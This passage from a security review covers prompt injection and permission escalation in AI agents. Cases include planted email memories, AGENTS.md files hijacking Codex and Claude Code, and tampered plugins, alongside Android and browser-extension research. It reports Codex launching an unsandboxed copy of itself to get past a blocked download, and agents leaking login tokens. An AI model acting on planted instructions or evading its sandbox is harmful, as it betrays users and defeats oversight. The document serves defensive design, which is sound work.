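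Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. But The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Manifold Security had found that another extension could still start the tasks by faking a click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark. Outsiders could no longer write Claude's instructions, but they could still choose which of the nine tasks it performed and when.

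This belongs with the Instagram case only if one counts the rogue extension, rather than the user, as the requester. The extension has no right to the user's mail, but Claude for Chrome attributes its click to the user, who does have that right. Checking the user's rights would therefore not stop the extension, so the software must first establish who clicked.

In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran without asking for approval. Manifold demonstrated that a fake click could start a task, but did not show that an attacker had obtained anyone's mail. The Hacker News unpacked the current version and independently confirmed that the check was missing.

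Manifold proposed a one-line code fix that rejects scripted clicks. It reported the problem on May 21, and Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying flaw, but had released no fix by July 14. Changing the model would not have helped, since the flaw was in the extension and the attack worked with all three Claude models that users could select. Manifold's proposed fix would not stop attacks that use planted text. In August, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zenity Labs showed that an email, calendar invitation or link could make five AI browsers, including Claude's, act against their users.

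### False memories planted by email

An outsider can also influence an agent long after it has read the planted text. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies personal agents that read email and keep notes between sessions. The outsider can send the agent's owner one email, and the agent has permission to update its own memory. If the agent saves a false claim from that email as a fact or as the owner's preference, it may act on the claim later, even though the owner never asked it to remember the claim and its permissions haven't changed.

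Leaving out the details of the agent's configuration, Zhang and colleagues describe the two stages as

$$(y, \Delta s) = A(s,t,x), \qquad s' = s \oplus \Delta s$$

$$(b, \Delta s_{\mathrm{tri}}) = A(s',q,\varnothing)$$

In the first stage, agent $A$ with memory $s$ reads the attacker's email $x$ while carrying out task $t$, such as checking the inbox. It produces a visible reply $y$ and changes its memory by $\Delta s$, giving the new memory $s'$. In a later session the owner makes a request $q$, and the altered memory influences the agent's behaviour $b$. The symbol $\varnothing$ means the agent reads no outside email at this stage, and $\Delta s_{\mathrm{tri}}$ is any further change to its memory.

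That empty input creates a problem for defences that lower an agent's privileges while it reads a stranger's text, because by the second stage that text has become part of the agent's own notes. The defence can still work only if each note is stored with its source.

The attack also has to go unnoticed by the owner. Owners can object if the agent tells them what it has saved, so Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the visible reply did not reveal the change. Some agents check mail on a schedule and may show their owner nothing. The researchers assume that owners rarely inspect stored memories, which seems plausible for notes that build up over weeks, but they did not measure this.

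The researchers trained a model to write the emails, using a simulated agent for practice. The model completed the whole attack in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4. They drew these cases from a set they had already filtered to keep only false memories that changed the agent's behaviour when inserted directly. The result shows that email can deliver a harmful memory, but not how often an arbitrary false claim would do damage.

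*Bad Memory* (2026) had more mixed results with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It was difficult to make the agents overwrite their memory files through untrusted content, but instructions already in those files could affect both current and later sessions. The results may differ from the first study's because that study used a specially trained attacker, or because the two teams tested different agents and kinds of memory.

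*Bad Memory* calls for defences that protect memory updates without stopping agents from adapting usefully. An agent could save details from emails, such as a changed flight time or a client's new address, with their source attached, and require the owner's confirmation before relying on them for a payment or another sensitive action. Blocking every update based on an email would be simpler, but the agent would lose these details.

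## Incidents in which add-ons widened what an agent could do

A false memory can mislead an agent without changing its permissions, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers found coding agents whose permissions an outsider could change. Planted text could make some of them rewrite their own settings. Others kept trusting an add-on after someone had replaced its code. Coding agents are especially exposed because their job is to edit files, and they usually keep their settings in ordinary files on the same computer.

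### Agents that could write their own settings

In August 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and the editor Visual Studio. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* in a public catalogue of software flaws, classes it as "command injection" and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, Copilot could change a project's files without the user's approval, including the file that held the editor's settings. Instructions planted in source code could therefore lead Copilot to edit those settings, which can include whether it has to ask before it acts. Copilot could thus use its permission to edit project files to switch off confirmation for all its other actions.

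The attacker needed no account on the victim's computer, but the victim had to take some action, such as working on a project that contained the planted text. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists the flaw as not exploited and notes an official fix. According to *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw affected Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 until 17.14.12. The mistake was to treat the settings like any other project file. A harness can avoid this by requiring a person to approve any edit to the settings, even if the agent can change the rest of the project without approval.

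Windsurf, another AI code editor, had a related flaw, which OX Security disclosed in April 2026, according to Forkast. Planted text could add a malicious server to Windsurf's list of tool servers, and that server then ran commands without any further action by the user. Adding a server goes further than relaxing a rule, because the new server brings its own code.

Later in 2026 someone tried this on a real company's computer. In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, Forever Security describes how its monitoring software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to tell agents how to work there, and agents treat the contents as instructions from their principal.

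Nobody knows how the file reached the computer. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file without the user clicking anything. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default and showed only a notification, while Brave asked first. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in the folder where the file was saved.

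Forever ran the attacker's file against OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex registered a new tool server in its own configuration, then installed the package named in the file. This worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, though most runs used a harmless substitute for the malware. Codex refuses a short request to install the package, so it helped that the file was long and read like routine engineering guidance.

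Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. The sandbox blocked the download, so Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts switched off. David attributes this step to the planted file, but *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the switch itself. In either case, restricting the first copy achieves little if it can start another without those restrictions.

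Claude Code was harder to fool. Forever wrote an instruction file for it that presented a new server address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code switched to that address in about half of the attempts, and then sent its requests and the user's login token to Forever's server. Cornelißen reports that Forever used a captured token to access the real service as that user. He credits the approval prompt with stopping the other half of the attempts, but Markovic notes that Claude Code also often refuses changes that look wrong, so the prompt may have stopped only some of them.

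These rates come from a company that sells monitoring for agents. Forever also found that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Its customers are companies, so we can't tell from this figure how many of their employees do this. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started in Downloads. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the research, though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

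Forever argues that the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is a fair description of reading the file, but it doesn't justify everything the agent did next. An instruction file has to be able to set how an agent formats code, but it doesn't need the power to register a tool server for the whole computer, and the harness could block that. Microsoft treated a similar power in Copilot as a vulnerability and fixed it.

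The folder's trusted status was also part of the problem. Markovic explains that Codex follows these files only in trusted folders, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. That trust then covers anything that arrives in the folder later.

### Approvals that outlived what the user approved

A shared project in Cursor, an AI code editor, can contain a file that lists the MCP tool servers the project uses. Cursor asked each user to approve a server before running it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) reports that in version 1.2.4 and earlier, if someone later replaced an approved server with a malicious command, Cursor ran the replacement without a warning or a new prompt.

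The attacker needed permission to change the shared project, which a colleague's stolen account would provide, or some other way to write files on the victim's computer. Check Point's researchers found the flaw, and the company's *CVE-2025-54136 – MCPoison* adds that the malicious command ran every time the victim opened the project. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 and notes that Cursor had more than a million users in January 2025.

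Cursor's old check amounted to

$$\mathrm{run}(a) \iff \mathrm{name}(a) \in N$$

where $a$ is an add-on and $N$ is the set of names the user has approved. Replacing the code leaves the name unchanged, so the check gives the same answer. A safer check is

$$\mathrm{run}(a) \iff (\mathrm{name}(a), H(a)) \in P$$

where $H(a)$ is a fingerprint computed from the add-on's contents and $P$ is the set of approved pairs. Any change to the contents produces a different fingerprint. The new pair is not in $P$, and the harness has to ask again.

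Some plugin marketplaces already record such fingerprints. Git, the system most developers use to store code, gives each saved version a 40-character identifier computed from its contents and history. A reviewer can inspect one version and "pin" the plugin to its identifier, so users should receive exactly the code the reviewer saw.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, showed that this did not work in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. All four requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. They used the identifier only as a name to look up, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make that name point to different code. In the notation above, the agents had the approved fingerprint but did not compute $H(a)$ for the code they installed.

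An attacker had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim had installed. AIR's earlier research suggests that this is realistic. It reported that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through their repositories. The victim didn't have to click anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin already in use.

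AIR reported the flaw to the four companies in June. Only two had a fix by September 21, when Sakis checked which agents were safe (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

| Agent | Company's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

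AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs inside the agent. If a marketplace accepted plugins only from hosting sites that block one form of the attack, it would exclude sites that the agents officially support and still not protect Gemini CLI.

Many plugins aren't even pinned to a specific version. Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. It also describes how one part of a plugin can call another, as when a skill invokes a command, which runs a script, which contacts a tool server. The user agreed to install the plugin but didn't approve each of these parts.

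Because of that chain, a fingerprint covers the files on the user's computer but not the code on the remote server they contact. The harness could also fingerprint the tool descriptions that the server sends and ask the user to approve them again if they change. This would have caught the WhatsApp attack in which a server rewrote its description after approval, but it would miss a server that kept the same description and started copying the data it received.

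A new approval also protects users only if they have a way to judge what they are approving. Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on October 29, 2026. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that it affected Windows and macOS users who installed or updated to either of two versions during that time. An Anthropic employee said the copies on the company's own channels were safe. An approval prompt would have shown a familiar product from a familiar company, and most people would probably have accepted it. Software could instead have compared the copy with a fingerprint published by Anthropic and rejected it.

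### Authority that lasted beyond the session

The settings that Codex changed in Forever's test apply to the whole computer, so every later session starts the attacker's tool server, whichever project the user opens. Someone who made the mistake once, while tidying the Downloads folder, would also expose unrelated work to that server.

The change to Claude Code applied to one project, but it gave the attacker two lasting advantages. The stolen token worked as a login from any computer. The attacker's server could also answer in place of the model and so choose the tool calls the harness runs. Cornelißen explains that the server could send its own commands from the next session on. Forever ran code within the original session in only about a fifth of its attempts.

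Deleting the planted file doesn't undo any of this. The user has to find and remove the changed settings by hand, then replace the tokens.

Criminals already use settings files this way. Trent describes malware from the Shai-Hulud family, which spreads through software packages and adds entries to the settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. The entries run the malware whenever a session starts or the user opens a folder. They are stored outside the infected package, so uninstalling it doesn't remove them. Google Cloud describes a malicious project file, linked to a known group of attackers, that was designed to run code when a developer opened the folder. Antivirus engines failed to detect it for several days.

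A harness could limit the damage by making changes expire at the end of the session, unless the user chooses to keep them. It could also record which session made each change, so that the user can reverse all of a session's changes together. Short-lived tokens would help with stolen logins, but not while the agent keeps sending new tokens to the attacker.

Approvals that users save on purpose can also cause problems. Claude Code lets users approve a command and choose not to be asked again. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), it saved the approved commands, including any passwords or keys they contained. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way across 1,994 public GitHub repositories, where users had published their saved approvals with their code. Storing permission records inside a project may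 therefore let collaborators change them and strangers read them.

### Keeping permission records out of reach

Two requirements would have prevented most of these failures. First, permission records must be stored where neither the agent nor its add-ons can change them. Telling the model not to change them is not enough. Second, an add-on that changes must be approved again before it runs.

It is also not enough for the harness to stop its file-editing tool from opening the settings, because many coding agents can run commands that change any file the user can change. The records need protection that these commands cannot get around, such as a separate account or a sandbox that excludes the records. The Codex test shows that the agent must also be unable to start a program outside the sandbox.

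Designers also have to decide what counts as a permission. In Claude Code, Forever changed a setting that held only a server address, but that address determined who received the user's token and who could send tool calls. The protected records should therefore include the addresses that receive credentials, the programs that run at startup and the list of trusted folders.

Instruction files are harder to put off limits to agents, because many developers want their agents to help maintain them. NVIDIA recommends using security software to protect the files' integrity and watching for unexpected changes. Such monitoring can reveal tampering with an existing file, but a new file in the Downloads folder has no earlier version to compare it with. It is safer to let these files guide an agent's work but not control its permissions.

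### The cost to users

Many people want an agent to configure itself. A developer might ask one to connect to the company's bug tracker and expect it to find a tool server, install it and start using it. If the agent can't change its own settings, the developer has to approve the change or make it themselves. In a company with strict controls, the change may have to wait for an administrator.

Asking a person for approval can be useful even when there is no attacker. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned tool servers they know from their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. A person asked to approve such a server could reject it if the prompt shows that its maker has abandoned it.

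The harness doesn't have to ask about every change. If $P$ is the set of actions the agent may take now and $P'$ is the set it could take afterwards, the harness can accept the change automatically when

$$P' \subseteq P.$$

An agent could then disconnect a tool server or restrict itself to one folder without asking anyone. For a change that adds authority, the agent could prepare the new settings and a person would confirm them in a window the agent cannot control, which would still spare the developer most of the tedious work. This approach depends on the harness calculating $P'$ correctly, which is difficult when an add-on contains code that can do anything the user can.

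If every update needs fresh approval, someone with twenty add-ons could face several requests a week, and a security fix would have to wait until the user approved it. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates where the agent does not fully verify them, which protects against replaced code but leaves old flaws in place for longer. A company can reduce the number of requests by having one reviewer approve each version for everyone, as long as every agent checks the fingerprint of what it installs.

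Individual users have no such reviewer. Their harness could ask them to approve only updates that request more access, but this would not have stopped Plugin4Shell, because the plugins already had all of the user's access and a malicious version didn't need to request more. Asking only about those updates becomes reasonable if each add-on runs in a sandbox with narrow limits. An automatic update to a calendar add-on could still misuse the calendar, but it could not reach the user's passwords or source code.

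## Android: what apps ask for and how permissions leak between them

Android runs each app in a sandbox with its own limited permissions, much as an agent's harness could run each add-on. But apps can send each other requests, so an app that has a permission may use it on behalf of one that doesn't. An early defence, IPC Inspection, prevents an app that sends a request from using the receiving app's permissions. It doesn't check the reply, though, and planted text usually reaches an agent through replies.

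### How Android separates apps

Android gives each app its own user ID and, by default, access only to its own files, rather than all of the user's access. For anything else, such as the camera or the contact list, the app needs a permission, which its developer lists in a file called the manifest. Permissions have three main levels.

| Level | Which apps get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Any app that lists it, automatically | Changing the wallpaper |
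| Dangerous | Apps whose user approves | Sending text messages |
| Signature | Apps signed with the same key as the software that defined the permission | Deleting other apps |

In 2011, Android prompted users to approve an app's whole list of permissions when they installed it. Since version 6.0, it has prompted them about dangerous permissions while the app is running.

Apps communicate through messages called intents. A developer can open four kinds of component to other apps: screens, background services, receivers for announcements (such as "the phone has started") and databases. Christan (2026) explains in *A Systematic Study of Security Enforcement at Android Inter-Component Boundaries* that two separate settings control access. One determines whether other apps can reach the component, and the other determines which permission they must hold. If a developer lets other apps reach the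 component but forgets to require a permission, every app on the phone can access it.

Sharing functions this way saves developers a lot of work. Beer Cloud, an app from around 2011 that finds bars serving a particular beer, had no barcode reader, so it used another app, ZXing, to scan the barcode and send back the result. ZXing prompted the user before using the camera, so Beer Cloud could not take pictures without the user's knowledge.

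### Permission re-delegation

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) examines cases where the receiving app is less careful. Permission re-delegation is a confused-deputy case in which an app with a user-granted permission performs a protected action for an app that lacks the permission. Suppose a messaging app may send texts and offers other apps a "notify" function. A game that may not send texts calls this function, which makes the messaging app send one. Android allows this because the messaging app has the permission. As with Hardy's compiler, the system checks the deputy's rights but not who requested the action.

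The researchers first estimated how many apps could have this problem. They took 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. Based on the manifests, 320 of the apps (37%) both held a dangerous or signature permission and had a service or receiver open to any caller. The researchers left out screens because they were looking for attacks a user would not notice.

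The 37% are apps worth examining, and the share that an attacker could exploit was probably smaller. An open component may do nothing that requires a permission, or the app's code might check who is calling. Such checks seem to have been rare. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, Felt and colleagues found only one that protected a service or receiver this way.

The researchers then looked for real flaws in the 16 system apps, 11 of which were in the at-risk group. They wrote software that traced paths through an app's code from a public entry point to a protected system call, then built attacks to test those paths. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five of the apps, and every attack ran in the background with no visible sign. These apps were on every Android 2.2 phone. The software missed some kinds of path, so the other system apps may have had flaws too. The study gives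 no vulnerability rate for third-party apps because the researchers built attacks only against system apps.

One of the five was the Settings app. When the user pressed certain buttons, the Settings screen sent a message to a receiver in the same app, which turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS tracking on or off. But the receiver accepted the same message from any app, so an app with no permissions could switch on GPS tracking, which should have required the user's approval. The developers had assumed only their own screen would send the message. Claude for Chrome failed in a similar way when it treated a script's click as the user's.

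A developer can fix such a flaw by checking the sender or requiring a permission. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several such flaws. But Felt and colleagues argue against relying on developers, because few are security experts and the flaw doesn't harm their own app. In a random sample of 20 apps from the survey, four exposed functions, apparently by accident. One of the four accepted any file that another app pointed to and loaded it as an update to itself.

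### IPC Inspection

IPC Inspection, the defence that Felt and colleagues propose, moves the fix into the operating system. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) Let $P_t(A)$ be the permissions that app $A$ holds at time $t$. When a requester $R$ sends a message to a deputy $D$ at time $t$,

$$P_t(D) = P_{t-1}(D) \cap P_{t-1}(R), \qquad P_t(R) = P_{t-1}(R).$$

When one app (the requester) asks another (the deputy) to act for it, the deputy keeps only the permissions that both apps hold. The requester's permissions don't change. Suppose a game tries to send a text by going through two other apps.

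| Event | Game | Address book | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {internet} | {internet, contacts} | {internet, contacts, texts} |
| The game messages the address book | {internet} | {internet} | {internet, contacts, texts} |
| The address book messages the messaging app | {internet} | {internet} | {internet} |

The messaging app can no longer send texts, so the game gains nothing by using an intermediary. If the address book had sent its message before receiving one from the game, the messaging app would have kept its access to contacts but still lost its permission to send texts.

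Android treats any message as something that may influence everything the receiver does next, so it doesn't have to inspect the message or determine whether it is malicious. Tracking provenance inside each app would be more precise, but Felt and colleagues rejected it because it would slow programs down more than tenfold and probably block too much.

IPC Inspection starts a new copy of the receiving app to handle the message, so the user's own copy keeps its permissions. Otherwise, any message from an app with fewer permissions could disrupt what the user was doing in the receiving app. Some apps, such as a music player, can run only as a single copy. These lose permissions with each message until they exit, unless they refuse messages from apps that lack the necessary permissions.

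The researchers' prototype blocked all the attacks they had built, but it would have made some honest apps request more permissions. Beer Cloud did not have the camera permission, so when it asked ZXing to scan something, the defence would remove that permission from ZXing and the scan would fail. To keep working, Beer Cloud would have to request access to a camera it never used directly. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the songs a user played to a website, would need four extra permissions, including some that the music player's service did not use. The defence would reduce re-delegation partly by encouraging over-privilege, which means holding or requesting more permissions than a program needs. Felt and colleagues suggest that Android could instead ask the user to let the two apps use the permission together temporarily, but they did not build that prompt.

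Bugiel, Davi and colleagues raise other objections in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android*. Apps that unexpectedly lose a permission are likely to crash, and running several copies of an app slows the phone. IPC Inspection also fails against malicious apps that deliberately pool their permissions. In an attack called Soundcomber, one app could record calls and another could use the internet, so together they could steal a credit card number that the user spoke. Felt and colleagues had set such collusion aside on the grounds that a malicious app could abuse its own permissions, but neither Soundcomber app had the permissions to carry out the theft alone.

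Bugiel and colleagues built a system that monitors messages, files and network connections between apps and blocks those that a central policy forbids. It caught every attack they tried, and it wrongly blocked nothing while 25 students used 50 apps. However, the policy included rules aimed at those attacks, so the test is only weak evidence that the system would catch new ones. Rules about combinations of actions would also suit agents, since the GitHub attack combined calls that were each permitted on their own.

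### Why replies matter more for agents

Felt and colleagues designed IPC Inspection to reduce an app's permissions when it receives a request but not when it receives a reply. For example, after ZXing returned a barcode, Beer Cloud sent the beer's details and the user's location to a server. ZXing had no location permission, so if its reply had reduced Beer Cloud's permissions, Beer Cloud would have stopped working. The researchers acknowledged that an app could return a malicious value that makes a more privileged app do harm, but they considered this uncommon.

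That was a reasonable choice for ordinary apps. Beer Cloud's programmers decided in advance what the app would do with a barcode, so a false barcode could lead the user to the wrong beer but would probably do little else. But a language model chooses its next action after reading the reply.

The mail assistant is the requester and the mail connector is the deputy. The stranger's message arrives in the connector's reply. Under IPC Inspection as designed, the assistant would keep its permission to pay and would pay the stranger's invoice.

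Extending the rule to replies would require deciding whose permissions to use. The connector's would be the wrong ones, since it is honest and only delivers the text. The stranger wrote it, and has no rights over the owner's accounts, so the rule would become

$$P_t(\text{assistant}) = P_{t-1}(\text{assistant}) \cap P(\text{stranger}) = \varnothing.$$

This is David C's rule again, and it has the same drawback: the assistant could not even open the next message.

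The extra copies in IPC Inspection suggest a partial solution. The harness could give the stranger's message to a second copy of the model that has no tools, and return only that copy's summary to the main one. But the summary is also a reply and could pass on the stranger's instruction, so the harness would have to restrict what comes back, for example to an amount and an account number, and then check it.

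An older method, history-based access control, reduces a program's permissions after it receives a reply, but lets the program restore them once it has checked the reply. Felt and colleagues rejected this because developers might restore permissions automatically whenever something failed. In an agent, the decision to restore permissions would have to come from the owner or a per-call check, because the model has already read the suspicious text.

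### Apps that request more than they need

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, measured over-privilege with a tool called Stowaway. It finds the system calls in an app's code and works out which permissions they could require. If $R$ is the set of permissions the app requests and $U$ is the largest set its code could use, the app is over-privileged when

$$R \setminus U \neq \varnothing.$$

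Working out $U$ was hard because Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 methods. The researchers modified Android to log every permission check, ran tests that covered 85% of its programming interface, and found 1,259 calls with checks. Android had no central policy for these checks, so a call was protected only if someone had put a check in the right place.

Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) as over-privileged. The researchers examined another 40 by hand and found that about 7% of the tool's warnings were false. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had only one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer, which suggests that developers were trying to request the right ones.

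Many developers misunderstood how deputies work. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% asked the phone's own Camera app to take the picture, and only the Camera app needed the permission. Under IPC Inspection, however, these apps would have needed it too. Some developers may also have deliberately requested permissions before they needed them, because Android did not automatically update an app if the new version requested more permissions.

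In a newer sample, *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026) found unused permissions in 1,952 of 9,875 apps, or about 20%. The two studies used different tools and samples, so the lower figure doesn't prove that developers have improved. Of the flagged apps, 248 still declared a permission that Android had deprecated in version 5.0. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) partly blames development tools that don't make developers remove outdated permissions, and pressure to release features quickly.

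### Permissions that spread without a prompt

An app can also gain permissions after its user has approved it. Android sorts permissions into groups, such as contacts or text messages, and once the user grants one permission, an update can add others from the same group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) describes a security app that reads text messages to collect login codes. An update could let it send messages too, including to premium-rate numbers.

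They compared successive versions of 2,244,575 apps and found additions of this kind in 381,026 of them, or 17%. Tests confirmed that Android 16 grants the new permission silently. The 17% measures what developers declared, not how many users had granted the first permission or how many apps misused the second.

Android does not apply the strict rule $P' \subseteq P$, under which an automatic change can add nothing to the existing permissions $P$. Its test is closer to

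$$G(P') \subseteq G(P),$$

where $G(P)$ is the set of groups to which those permissions belong. Adding the right to send texts to the right to read them passes the second test but fails the first. A harness that treated "email" as one permission would make the same mistake.

Google groups permissions to avoid wearing users out with prompts. Akanji and colleagues built an app that notifies the user when an app gains a permission without a prompt. On one phone it recorded 23 such additions in 96 days, about one every four days. That rate of notifications seems bearable, though a single phone is weak evidence.

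The same study found a modern form of re-delegation. Developers can define their own permissions to guard their apps' data. If they don't choose a protection level, Android uses "normal", which automatically grants the permission to any app that lists it. The researchers found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app could get sensitive data from the other this way, including contacts, text messages and medical records. For example, the user had allowed the app sharing the contacts to read them, but had never approved the app receiving them. The researchers' test apps retrieved such data on Android 16.

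Google's own apps still have gaps too. Christan ran 120 checks on more than 30 Google and Android packages, using an Android 17 phone and a test app with no special permissions. Tests on the phone confirmed 54 gaps. In one, a Gmail screen that handles login results accepted them from any app, so an attacker could forge one. Christan deliberately looked where failures seemed likely, so the results don't show an overall failure rate.

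Apart from 11 components that Christan included as examples of good protection, the defences held only in some databases and background services. Android gives developers ready-made ways to check each request to a database or background service. The sample is hand-picked, but the pattern suggests that agent platforms should build in per-call authorization instead of leaving it to each tool's developer.

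### Protected data without permission

Some apps get data they have no permission to read without tricking a more privileged app into handing it over. For *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon, Feal and colleagues ran 88,113 apps from the US Google Play Store on real phones. Software simulated taps for ten minutes on each version of each app, while the researchers searched the network traffic for data the app had no permission to read. When they found such data, they reverse-engineered the code to learn where it came from.

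Software libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, shared the phone's permanent identification number through its memory card. When an app had permission to read the number, the library inside it saved a copy to a file, and the same library in other apps read the file. The researchers saw 13 apps send the number without having that permission. IPC Inspection would miss this covert channel, a hidden path between cooperating programs, because neither app sends the other a message.

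Other apps used side channels, which are routes to protected data that the system leaves unguarded. The game engine Unity obtained the phone's network hardware address through a low-level system call, and 42 apps sent it to Unity without the required permission. A library from the advertising company OpenX first requested the Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal where the user is, in the approved way. If Android refused, the library tried to read the address from an unprotected system file. OpenX's programmers had to code that workaround in advance, but an agent may find one itself, as Codex did when it started a copy of itself outside its sandbox.

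These libraries also had all the permissions of the apps that contained them, much as an add-on that runs inside the harness has the harness's access. Google announced fixes for many of the channels in Android 10, but Reardon and colleagues criticised the company for not protecting phones that could not upgrade.

### What the measurements miss

Static analysis, which reads code without running it, can miss code that an app loads while running, as well as calls whose names the app works out only then. Stowaway could not fully resolve such calls in 105 of the 900 apps. Static analysis can also count code that never runs. Tests that run the app avoid that error, but they miss anything they don't trigger, and simulated taps often can't get past a login screen.

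The two methods can give very different numbers. Reardon and colleagues saw 42 apps use Unity's side channel but found the code for it in 12,408. All but 748 already had permission to read the address, so the larger number greatly overstates how many apps got around Android's rules.

Neither method can determine what the user wanted. When someone taps a phone number on a web page, the browser requests a call through the phone's dialler. This is useful re-delegation, but someone has to judge its purpose to classify it as a feature or a flaw. Similarly, an app can use every permission it requests and still use one for something the user would have refused.

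Over-privilege is harder to define for an agent. An app's code limits what it can do, so Stowaway could calculate $U$. An agent can call any tool it has been given, so $U$ contains every permission behind those tools and $R \setminus U$ is empty. By Stowaway's definition, the mail assistant is not over-privileged even when it holds a payment tool while summarising mail. A better measure is

$$R \setminus N(q),$$

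where $N(q)$ is the set of permissions needed for request $q$. The permission to pay is excess when the owner asks for a summary, but not when the owner asks the assistant to pay the plumber. Nobody can find $N(q)$ by reading the agent's code, because it depends on the request.

An attacker also has more choice with an agent. The vulnerable receiver in Android's Settings let any sender turn three functions on or off, while a stranger who can steer an agent may be able to use any of its tools, in any order. Google could fix Settings by checking who sent one kind of message, and no change of wording would get around that check. The mail assistant's payment tool can still be misused through any text the model reads, unless the harness checks each payment.

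## Browser extensions: broad permissions, weak separation and later updates

Browser extensions are third-party programs that add features to a web browser, such as ad blocking or password storage. Many read the same pages as their user, including text that strangers wrote, while the user is logged in to mail and bank accounts. An extension is therefore in much the same position as the mail assistant. Browser makers have tried to separate extensions from web pages, limit their permissions and review them before publication. These measures have helped, but they work poorly against an extension that changes after the user installs it.

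### From full access to a permission list

Early Firefox extensions ran with all of their user's privileges, so they could write any file and start any program. A malicious web page that exploited a bug in an extension could do the same. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010), Barth, Saxena and Boodman examined 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less access than this. Firefox gave every extension the same access, so the excess doesn't show that developers asked for too much. Removing it would have been hard, because 76% of the extensions used programming interfaces more powerful than they needed. For example, an extension that only has to save its settings might do so through an interface that can write any file.

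Google adopted the researchers' alternative design for Chrome. It uses privilege separation, dividing each extension into content scripts and a core extension. Content scripts read and change web pages, and in the original design they could otherwise only send messages to the core. The core holds the permissions, runs in a separate process and does not interact with web pages directly. A second mechanism, isolated worlds, keeps a content script's functions and variables separate from the page's, so the page cannot tamper with them. The developer must also list the browser functions and websites that the core may use. An attacker who takes over the core gets all the listed access but cannot add to it.

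### How well the separation held

Carlini, Felt and Wagner, in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested this design on the 50 most popular Chrome extensions of June 2011 and 50 chosen at random. They read the code, fed the extensions malicious data and built attacks to confirm the flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, 27 of which had a flaw in the core. Of the 50 random extensions, which better represent the whole store, 18 were vulnerable.

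Isolated worlds worked best. Only three extensions had a vulnerable content script, even though developers often inserted untrusted data into pages as HTML, which can include scripts. Isolated worlds contain the effects of this mistake in content scripts, but they did not protect cores, where it caused 20 of the 50 vulnerabilities.

Privilege separation was less reliable because an extension's content script and its core have to communicate. The researchers took 61 extensions with sound content scripts and asked what an attacker could do after taking over the script. In 38% of them, the script could get the core to use some or all of its permissions. AdBlock's content script, for example, sent the core the name of a function to run. The developers meant it to choose from a fixed set, but the core did not check the name and would run other functions, including one that executes arbitrary code.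 The core was a confused deputy inside a single program, because it would use its own permissions on behalf of a script that lacked them.

Some hostile text reached an extension's core without passing through a content script. The Speeddial extension listed recently closed pages, and its core got their titles directly from the browser. A page could put a script in its title, and the core would run it. Carlini and colleagues found five vulnerabilities of this kind. Tool descriptions bypass checks on an agent's tool calls in a similar way.

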